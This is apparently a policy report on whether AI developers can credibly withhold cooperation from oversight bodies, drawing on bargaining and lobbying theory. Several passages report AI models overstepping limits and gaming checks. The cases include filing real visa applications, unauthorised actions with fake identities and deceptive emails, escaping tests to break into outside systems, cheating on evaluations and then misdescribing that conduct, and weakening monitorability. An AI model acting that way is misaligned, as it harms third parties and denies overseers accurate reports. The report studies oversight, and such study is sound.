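# Whether AI developers can credibly refuse to take part in government oversight bodies

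## What oversight bodies ask of AI developers, and what a developer can refuse

Governments oversee artificial intelligence (AI) by testing AI systems, gathering advice about them, and writing and enforcing rules. This oversight centres on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Their competitors include Mistral in France and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

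Developers have their models before anyone else does and hold the records of how they trained them, so an overseer without their help starts at a disadvantage. An oversight body is any body that a government runs or convenes to test, advise on or regulate AI, whether or not it has legal powers. Participation is whatever a developer gives such a body: access to a model, information, staff time, a signature or attendance at meetings. Withholding means refusing, suspending or limiting that participation, alone or with others.

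Much of AI developers' participation in oversight bodies is voluntary, especially in the United States and Britain. A developer that objects to a body's plans can therefore threaten to stop cooperating, and officials must judge whether the threat is serious and how much they would lose if the company carried it out. Both judgements depend on the kind of body, because councils, testing laboratories, codes of conduct and regulators require different things from a company.

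| Kind of body | What the developer supplies | Does the law require it? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory council or task force | Senior people's time, advice, reports | No | Homeland Security's AI board (2024–25); Super Intelligence Force |
| Testing institute or review scheme | Unreleased models, often without safeguards; technical help | Not in the US or UK | CAISSI; the US review framework of August 2026; UK AI Security Institute |
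| Voluntary code or accord | A signature and changes to its own practice | No | White House accord; EU Code of Practice |
| Regulator | Documents, information, compliance | Yes | EU AI Office; state authorities in California and New York |

### Councils and task forces

The best-known advisory council on AI, the US Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board, no longer exists. The department, which helps to protect power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure, set up the board in April 2024. Its 22 founding members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent Alphabet, along with academics, civil rights leaders and elected officials. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, written with the board's advice, on who should do what to keep AI in infrastructure safe. Two months later the incoming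 Trump administration ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees, which ended the board too.

Its nearest successor, the Super Intelligence Force, is made up of officials. President Trump announced it on 4 October 2026, a few days after ordering federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Hindustan Times) lists the head of the Federal Trade Commission, a Pentagon undersecretary and the head of the government's personnel office as vice chairs. The Force has 120 days to send the president its recommendations. MeriTalk (2026) counts from the announcement, while *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter. Either way, the report is due in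 the first half of February 2027.

The Force wants developers to tell it promptly when something goes wrong. Its first case came from Anthropic, which disclosed in October that a model under test, told to fill in a practice copy of a government form, had found the real one on a live State Department website. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The Force then told developers that they must disclose such incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*), and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

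That "must" is not based on any new rule. The Force's first meeting discussed no new laws or regulations, according to a White House account that Stan relays. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued the next day, lists "Notify Government" as the ninth of ten voluntary practices. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that get around its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A developer that did not report such an incident would defy the Force but break no rule the Force has made. Clayton has cited the visa case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, so this may change.

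### Testing institutes and the US review scheme

A testing institute's scientists try to find out what a model can do, especially whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The Commerce Department set up the American institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It now appears as CAISSI in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, and is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing.

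In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements to fit the administration's priorities, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Under these agreements, government evaluators examine models before and after public release and can work in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

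The agreements matter most for the version of the model that developers give evaluators, which often has its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model decline a request for, say, a nerve agent recipe. An evaluator who sees only the public version learns how well the refusals hold but little about what the model can do without them. No statute requires a company to hand over a version with reduced safeguards, and as of May the centre itself had no permanent legal standing. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* that in late June Meta was the last large American developer without an agreement.

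*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, created a second American channel, which runs through the security agencies. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and code-breaking service, uses a classified set of tests to decide whether a model's cyber abilities are advanced enough to make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days.

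The 30 days are counted back from the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", selected organisations that receive it early so they can strengthen their own defences. People often describe the period as a review before public release, but general release may come later still. The order also bars reading its section on frontier models as authority for any mandatory licence or clearance.

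Officials filled in the scheme over the summer and then kept it secret. On 4 August they briefed a group of companies at the White House, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and those present agreed to the arrangement, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. What outsiders know of it comes from unnamed people familiar with the meeting, so the details deserve some caution. By these accounts:

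- The framework covers closed models (those whose developer keeps the underlying files) that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had clearly defined neither of those last two terms.
- Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, not at an early stage of training.
- During the review the model sits in a high-security environment with detailed logs of access, and the developer's own employees may have only limited use of it.
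- Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fall outside the scheme. The Straits Times, in *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, carried a Bloomberg report that this spares the leading Chinese developers.

Limits on the developer's own staff would make this request more burdensome than an ordinary test, because developers use unreleased models internally. The secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell why a company has not submitted a model. Companies that missed the briefing may stay out because they know too little about the terms, according to people who spoke to Semafor. Others may be refusing on principle, or may have a model that fell below the threshold.

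Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release on similar terms. Lawyers at the firm Skadden describe its arrangements with developers as "currently voluntary", but judge its role more settled than the American scheme (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). Microsoft signed an agreement with the institute in May. Taking part can bring a developer bad publicity. In cybersecurity tests in July, the institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off key cyber safeguards. The two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including using fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails, and the findings became public with the companies named.

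### Codes and accords

On 29 September 2026, the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary one-page White House accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company commits to four layers of control: internal monitoring of what the models can do, a separate internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the text at length.

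None of the four layers sends anything to the government. The auditor answers to the company and the reports go to its directors, so Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as telling companies to police themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, though the text allows that its contents may one day become law. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft had by then agreed to let CAISI test its models, so a missing signature is weak evidence that a company does not cooperate.

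The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it is tied to a statute. The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models in the European market, and signing the Code is one way to show compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta signed nothing (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A provider that declines the Code still has every duty under the Act and must show compliance some other way.

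### Regulators

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces those duties, which have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The United States has no federal counterpart for frontier models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent agency modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-run body that polices American stockbrokers. Companies would have a significant say in the agency's safety reviews. New York and California have passed their own laws regulating frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). California's 2025 act requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, so a developer that withholds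 such a report may break state law even if it breaks no federal rule.

### Credible threats, fallbacks and holdouts

Three terms from the study of bargaining help in judging what a refusal is worth, and a car pool can illustrate them. Ana drives three colleagues to work. Petrol costs £8 a day, and the four of them pay £2 each. Ana wants to leave at 7:00 instead of 7:30, and she tells the others she will drive alone unless they agree.

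Driving alone would cost Ana £8, which is £6 more than she pays now. If the early start is worth more than £6 a day to her, her threat is credible, meaning the others believe it because carrying it out would be in her interest when the time came. If it is worth only £3, she is bluffing, and colleagues who can work that out may wait for her to give in. Even then, she might drive alone for a week at a loss so that the others believe her next time.

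A fallback is what each side would do, and how well it would fare, if cooperation ended. Ana's fallback is the £8 drive. Her passengers' fallback is a £3 bus, which would leave each of them £1 a day worse off. They may believe the threat and still prefer the bus to getting up half an hour earlier. Without the bus, the same threat would probably work. A threat can therefore be believable without being effective, and its effectiveness depends mostly on the other side's fallback.

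Suppose a fifth colleague on the same road, Dev, declines to join and keeps driving himself. Dev is a holdout, a single party that stays outside an arrangement its peers have joined. With five people the petrol would come to £1.60 each, so his absence costs each of the others 40p a day and they have little reason to plead with him. They would have much more reason if he held the only permit for the office car park.

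The June order sets no penalty for developers that stay out of the scheme, but Levi and colleagues warn that these companies may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources, or becoming trusted partners for other companies' new models. If a developer refuses to take part, the government is left with what it can learn from rival developers, or from the product once it is on sale.

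### Three acts that are easy to confuse

A report that a company has "refused oversight" could mean that it resigned from a council, denied a tester access, or disobeyed a legal duty.

Leaving an advisory council is lawful and easy to reverse. The company gives up its chance to shape the advice, and the council loses an informed member and a well-known name, but officials can still use the same evidence. A company can also leave a council and keep sending its models to government testers.

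Denying a tester access is equally lawful in the United States and Britain, and the lost access is harder to replace. Once a model is on the market, an institute can use it as any customer would, with the safeguards on, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model or a version without safeguards. The denial may also go unnoticed, because a company can stop acting on an agreement, send a model late, or supply a weaker version without announcing anything.

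A company that disobeys a legal duty can be investigated and fined, and it cannot present its refusal as ending voluntary cooperation. Most of the confusion on this point comes from the Code of Practice. Meta acted lawfully when it declined to sign the Code, but it must still meet the requirements of the EU AI Act, as must the companies that signed.

Refusing a government's demands as a customer is different from refusing its oversight. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company would not lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. The dispute was over how the military could use a product it had bought, and Anthropic still renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI.

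The legal line between these acts can also move without any change in a company's conduct. For now, a developer that tells the Super Intelligence Force nothing about a control incident is ignoring a request. If the Force recommends mandatory reporting in February and Congress enacts it, failing to report will be an offence.

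## What an oversight body cannot learn or do without the developers

In the car pool, Ana's threat worked only if her passengers had no good bus. Likewise, a developer's threat to stop cooperating is weaker the more an oversight body could still learn and do without it. Governments can replace a developer's money fairly easily, but they can hardly replace an unreleased model.

| What the developer supplies | Nearest replacement | How good the replacement is |
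|---|---|---|
| Models before release, safeguards off | Tests of the public version; open-weight models | Poor: late, and likely to understate what the model can do |
| Internal models, training data and research records | Published scores; former staff; legal demands | Poor without legal force |
| Reasoning traces and logs | Watching what the model does | Fair for counting bad behaviour, poor for explaining it |
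| Incident reports | Victims, journalists, whistleblowers | Patchy: outsiders miss incidents that only the company's logs record |
| Engineers' time | Hired experts | Fair, but they need someone to explain the company's data |
| Computing power and money | Public budgets | Good, if the developer still sells access |

### Access before release

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. AISI set the model a hacking exercise and watched whether the model would go beyond its instructions, for instance by tampering with software that other people install. Another AI model simulated everything that GPT-6 Astra could see and act on, so nobody was at risk. AISI also turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block such activity. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model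 made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. With only the public version, AISI would have had to run the simulation after launch and would have seen only what the filters let through.

AISI's hardest hacking test also depended on OpenAI's help. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. Engadget reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of about 15 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect the public versions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations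 to take legacy systems offline. A test with the safeguards on would have been a weaker basis for that advice.

Evaluators need no permission to test open-weight models. In July AISI and its American counterpart CAISI jointly tested one of the best, Kimi K3 from China's Moonshot, and AISI reported that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. The Zero Energy results show how much a small lag can matter. An evaluator whose newest model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI was already testing in July, would have concluded in December that the network was secure.

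In September AISI itself lost access to at least one model. In a published letter, it said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The White House had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from British testers until an American review was complete. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited "the conversations we've had" and conceded that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" could not count on any arrangement being permanent (Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Ministers never confirmed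 that AISI had lost access to more than one model.

### Internal models and research records

Studying a finished model shows little about how fast its developer is building the next one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated that question inside Anthropic this autumn. METR is not a government body, but its investigation is the clearest recent record of what an outsider can learn with a developer's help, and of how much the developer can then keep from everyone else.

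METR wanted to measure how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, Anthropic supplied scores for unreleased models, figures on training methods and computing power, staff surveys and counts of code written. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, though the agreed scope left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic judged the information too sensitive to share. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that helps build better AI):

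- Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.
- Benchmark scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the speed-up.
- METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed data arrived.

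METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives readers the main conclusions without most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

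Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement printed in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, worsening the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable argument against publication, but a weaker one against showing the full report to a government evaluator who can keep secrets. Without a legal demand, Anthropic would still choose whether to give the evaluator that access.

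Outsiders had some idea of the answer beforehand. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 in September, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's figure did not surprise him. But he also notes that METR's own staff had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. He adds that the public models alone are consistent with one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress, which the scores of unreleased models rule out.

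Anthropic also left information out of its public risk report in August, which described AI's boost to its research as significant but short of a doubling. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An official who had read only the public report would have had less reason to suspect that the threshold had been crossed.

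Developers also have security reasons for limiting what outsiders see, since each new person or system with access to a closed model is another possible source of leaks. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) ran workshops that matched types of access to their risks and to ways of reducing those risks. Some withholding is therefore ordinary caution, and a threat to withhold more can be hard to distinguish from it.

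### Reasoning traces and logs

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and evaluators read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of what the model is trying to do. AISI learned how much it needs the full text from a study of cheating that it published in July. It tested five leading models, running each one 475 times according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Each model had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. Another AI model then read the records of each run and marked any step that broke the rules or went outside the task.

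All five models tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for answers or attacking the machine that ran the test. One, stuck on a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems. When AISI asked the models about their conduct afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

AISI then checked whether the models had reasoned about cheating before they did it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* leaves GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of that analysis because the institute did not have full access to their reasoning. It could still count their cheating but could not explain it. For some purposes, evaluators need that explanation. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI review of the model's reasoning to judge whether GPT-5 was deliberately doing badly, which would have made all its scores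 misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions, which only OpenAI could have given, raised the evaluators' confidence in the results.

The traces may be becoming less useful. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported from AISI's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A developer that refused to share traces would then be withholding less useful evidence. But evaluators would need other evidence instead, such as records of what happens inside the model as it runs, and only the developer can provide those for a closed model.

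In the cheating study, more capable models did not cheat more, and AISI concluded that the behaviour depends largely on the details of each developer's training. Testing a rival's model of similar capability may therefore give an oversight body a fair idea of what a refusing developer's model can do, but a poor idea of what it will do when nobody has told it to stop.

### Incidents, experts and money

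On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, as CBS News reported in *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*. Meta disclosed a case of its own on 6 August. Victims can report break-ins they notice, but the public learned of the three Anthropic cases because Anthropic searched its records.

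Legal demands work better once somebody has reported an incident. Within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, 15 Republican state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve its documents, and a House of Representatives committee had asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). Officials who have heard nothing do not know what to ask for. Whistleblowers can alert them, and both Anthropic and OpenAI support industry-wide legal protection for whistleblowers. But whistleblowers report what they happen to see, and a tip does not give evaluators the company's logs or a model to test.

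The time a developer's engineers spend helping evaluators is easy to overlook because nobody publishes it. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believed knew more than anyone about measuring the speed-up. They met the evaluators often, collected data and did some of the analysis. METR's staff are the kind of experts a government would hire, yet even with this help they kept revising their view of the bottlenecks. Without it, they would probably have taken longer or settled on an early, mistaken conclusion.

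Money is the input a government can most easily supply itself. AISI has warned that cheap tests can understate a model's cyber abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex reported in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). But in the Zero Energy runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts would have cost about $2,000 at the median of $168 a run, far less than five months of staff time.

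Nonprofit evaluators depend on developers more than states do. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but KSL noted in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that AI companies give it model access and tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for testing. A state can buy its own tokens, but only if the developer is willing to sell them.

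### Expertise as a subsidy

Political scientists have long asked why officials rely on the businesses they regulate, and one answer is that officials are short of time. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff studied lobbying in the US Congress. The usual theories treated lobbying as a way to buy votes or change minds, but neither theory explained why lobbyists spend most of their effort on lawmakers who already agree with them. The sums were also oddly small. By one estimate, farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their donations by only $180.

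Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, proposed that lobbyists mostly give friendly lawmakers labour and information, which helps them do more of what they already wanted to do. Suppose a lawmaker's office has 100 staff hours a month for AI and housing. Each piece of AI work takes 20 hours, and the office completes two, leaving 60 hours for housing. If a developer's experts offer to do half the work on each AI piece, the office can complete four in the same 40 hours. It does twice as much AI work, though the lawmaker's opinions and the time spent on housing have not changed. Hall and Deardorff call this a matching grant, because the help is useful only if the lawmaker puts in hours too.

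If the developer withdraws its experts, the office goes back to two pieces a month. This hurts the officials who welcomed the help, but not a lawmaker who distrusted the company and never accepted any. A threat to withhold expertise is therefore strongest against officials who are friendly to the developer. A minister who already wants compulsory testing might even welcome a walkout as an argument for it.

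Officials may also depend on a company more than they need to. In the model in *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (2019), policymakers and lobbies can both gather information and pay for policy work, and policymakers sometimes deliberately get a lobby to cover the cost. An agency that lets developers do its technical work might be able to do that work itself if it had to. If so, a walkout would hurt it less than its current dependence suggests.

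A company that dislikes what an agency is doing can use its experts to help legislators challenge the agency. Hall and Miler (2008), in *What Happens After the Alarm?*, extended the subsidy idea to legislators' oversight of agencies, arguing that lobbyists help sympathetic legislators intervene in agency decisions. A developer could keep sending models to CAISI while helping members of Congress contest CAISI's plans, which may have fewer drawbacks for the company than leaving.

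These studies concern legislators and apply only loosely to a testing institute. Institute scientists look for faults in the developer's product, so the developer is not simply helping an ally. But like legislators, the scientists are short of time and staff, and money cannot fix all of that shortage.

### Whether public attention weakens the leverage

Pepper Culpepper, another political scientist, examined when expertise gives businesses influence over the rules that govern them. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. The stakes were high, but voters rarely paid attention. Parties and legislatures mostly left the subject alone, and organised managers got much of what they wanted through their ability to lobby and politicians' deference to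 their expertise. Culpepper argued that this advantage shrinks when the public starts to care, because politicians can then win votes by opposing business.

If that is right, AI developers' leverage should have fallen sharply in 2026. News coverage and official letters are rough measures of public attention, but both suggest that it rose. The summer's break-ins reached mainstream news, and attorneys general and members of Congress sent letters within days. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, the British government was considering compulsory testing in August, though it had announced nothing.

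Public attention is most likely to help a testing body when it is about the most advanced models. In October 2025 the policy writer Anton Leicht expected public concern about children and jobs to crowd out concern about those models. Shakeel Hashim, who relayed the argument in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, agreed on that point but thought worried voters still put safety campaigners in a strong position. But the next summer, the headlines were about the most advanced models.

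Even so, the rules changed little. The US government's testing scheme remained voluntary, and the White House accord of September left the companies to police themselves. The companies also supplied many of the proposals for what should come next, which *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares. Anthropic wants an agency that can block a dangerous release, and would assign outside assessors at random. Google would have developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects review before release and would instead lend the government technical staff and partly trained models during training. Officials would then see models earlier than they do now, and would rely more on Meta's staff to interpret what they saw.

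Public attention made it more awkward for Anthropic to withhold evidence. On the day METR published, McCandlish publicly defended the redactions and said Anthropic was still weighing their pros and cons, but most of the evidence stayed redacted. Public concern can make politicians more willing to compel a company or to pay for their own evaluators. It does not give those evaluators access to unreleased models, and the tests they build go out of date quickly. AISI had expected one such test, Zero Energy, to resist models until at least the end of 2026, but GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on its first attempt.

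## What a seat gives the government and what it gives the developer

A developer gives an oversight body legitimacy as well as models and records. When the developer's chief executive takes a seat or signs a code, the public can see that the people who build these systems accept the body's right and competence to decide. A government cannot get that acceptance by hiring more staff. In return, the developer learns early what officials are planning, helps write the rules, earns some goodwill and can cite its membership as a sign that it behaves responsibly. A walkout would end this exchange even if the company kept sending its models to testers.

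During the Second World War, Sweden's government had to impose severe regulations, and it usually gave seats on the commissions that ran them to the organisations the rules would affect most. The managing director of the Swedish Employers' Confederation, for example, headed the National Industrial Commission. Rothstein (1988), in *State and Capital in Sweden*, judges that the arrangement worked very well on the whole, both as policy and in winning public acceptance. It also spread the blame, because employers and unions helped settle individual cases and so shared responsibility for them with the government.

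AI oversight offers officials the same two benefits. According to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission described its code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders". Trump asked the companies that signed the September accord for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not said how it will check on them. If a signatory's model does serious damage, officials can say that the company had given its word.

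Industry's presence can also reduce a body's legitimacy. Members who understand the technology may increase public trust in a council, but the public may also distrust it because those members work for the companies it is supposed to watch. The drafting of the Code shows both effects.

### What the developers gained while the Code was being written

The Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft the Code from September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment in plenary sessions and workshops (Euronews, 2025). Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found that about 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops. Its sources said they never received the promised minutes. In the larger meetings, participants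 could not unmute themselves. They submitted questions beforehand through an app, and others voted on which ones officials should answer.

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and several of its sources are anonymous. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the developers in the same process. But others besides the campaigners have also alleged unequal access. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end. Members of the European Parliament then complained that most developers had reportedly seen the final draft while Parliament had not been consulted.

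The developers could also threaten not to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would stay out unless the text changed significantly, and Google cast doubt on its participation. One civil society representative told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" without the developers' signatures, so the drafters had to give the companies enough to get them to sign.

The third draft did change in their favor. Google and Microsoft had both asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to be removed from the list of risks that every developer of an advanced model must assess, and the drafters moved it to an optional list. They also softened the copyright chapter, replacing a duty to investigate the copyright status of datasets bought from others with a duty to "make reasonable efforts" to obtain information about it.

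It is uncertain how much of this the threats achieved, because the Commission was already trying to lighten regulation and the US government was also pressing it. The identical wording could mean that Google and Microsoft coordinated, as the campaigners believe, or that both copied a trade association's text. Meta, which had objected most loudly, did not sign even after the drafters weakened the text.

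### The signatory taskforce

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. Signatories may join a taskforce that the AI Office chairs, and Werner (2026), in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, reports that most have joined. Members discuss how to apply the Code's commitments, comment on guidance and hear what officials expect of them. They cannot bind the AI Office, which consults the public separately.

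The rules require only one meeting a year, but demand seems to have been higher. Bertuzzi (2026) reported that the taskforce first met at the end of January, and the fourth meeting took place on 17 July. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes what the AI Office told the companies there:

- Studying how people use a model after release can help a developer to assess its risks, alongside the tests it ran before release.
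- Developers should rely on "marginal-risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. These clauses in a company's safety policy let it go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe one.
- Copyright holders must be able to find out which web crawlers a developer uses to gather training data, and whether those crawlers obey a website's instructions to stay away.

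The Commission's power to fine developers began 16 days later. A company considering invoking a marginal-risk clause that summer would have wanted to know how the Commission interpreted the clause, and to argue against that interpretation if it disagreed. Non-members could learn the gist afterwards from the summaries the AI Office publishes, but these are brief and leave out commercially confidential information. Only members get the details and the chance to respond.

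Signing also changes how officials treat a company. The European Commission's *General FAQ* promises signatories "increased trust" and says enforcement will focus on whether they follow the Code. The Commission gave them time after signing to implement the commitments and said it would treat them as acting in good faith in the meantime. Companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the Code's, point by point. Anyone who influences how the Code is interpreted therefore also influences the standard that officials will apply to non-signatories such as Meta.

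This means a signatory loses little by leaving the taskforce but a lot by leaving the Code. It can stop attending meetings and keep the lighter treatment. It can also withdraw its signature at any time, but it would still have to comply with the AI Act. Suppose the AI Office's reading of one measure costs a company €5 million a year. Outside the Code, the company might satisfy the Act in its own way for €4 million but spend another €2 million answering extra requests. Leaving would cost it €1 million a year, and officials who can work this out have little reason to believe a threat to leave. The threat is more believable if the company expects lax enforcement, because it would then expect to spend less on extra requests.

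### Co-optation

A seat may also change what the person who holds it wants. Co-optation means bringing critics or interested parties into a body so that they come to support what it does. The sociologist Philip Selznick made the idea famous with *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress created the authority in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop one of the poorest regions of the United States. Its leaders feared local hostility and promised to work through existing local institutions.

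In farming, that meant handing much of the programme to the state agricultural colleges and their county agents, who had close ties to the Farm Bureau, an organisation of mostly better-off farmers. The colleges supported the authority in return, but the authority also took their side in disputes. It opposed federal agencies that helped poor tenant farmers, and it gave up much of its plan to keep the land around its reservoirs in public ownership.

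Selznick separated this from a weaker kind of co-optation, in which an organisation shares the appearance and the work of authority but keeps the power. He put the local associations that helped distribute the authority's fertiliser in that group. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the authority's early years, puts more weight on the political conflicts of the New Deal and on plain domination, so Selznick's explanation may be incomplete. His distinction is still useful for judging a developer's seat. A council that meets twice a year to approve a finished document gives its members the appearance of authority, while the signatory taskforce may give its members some real power.

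### Five Swedish boards

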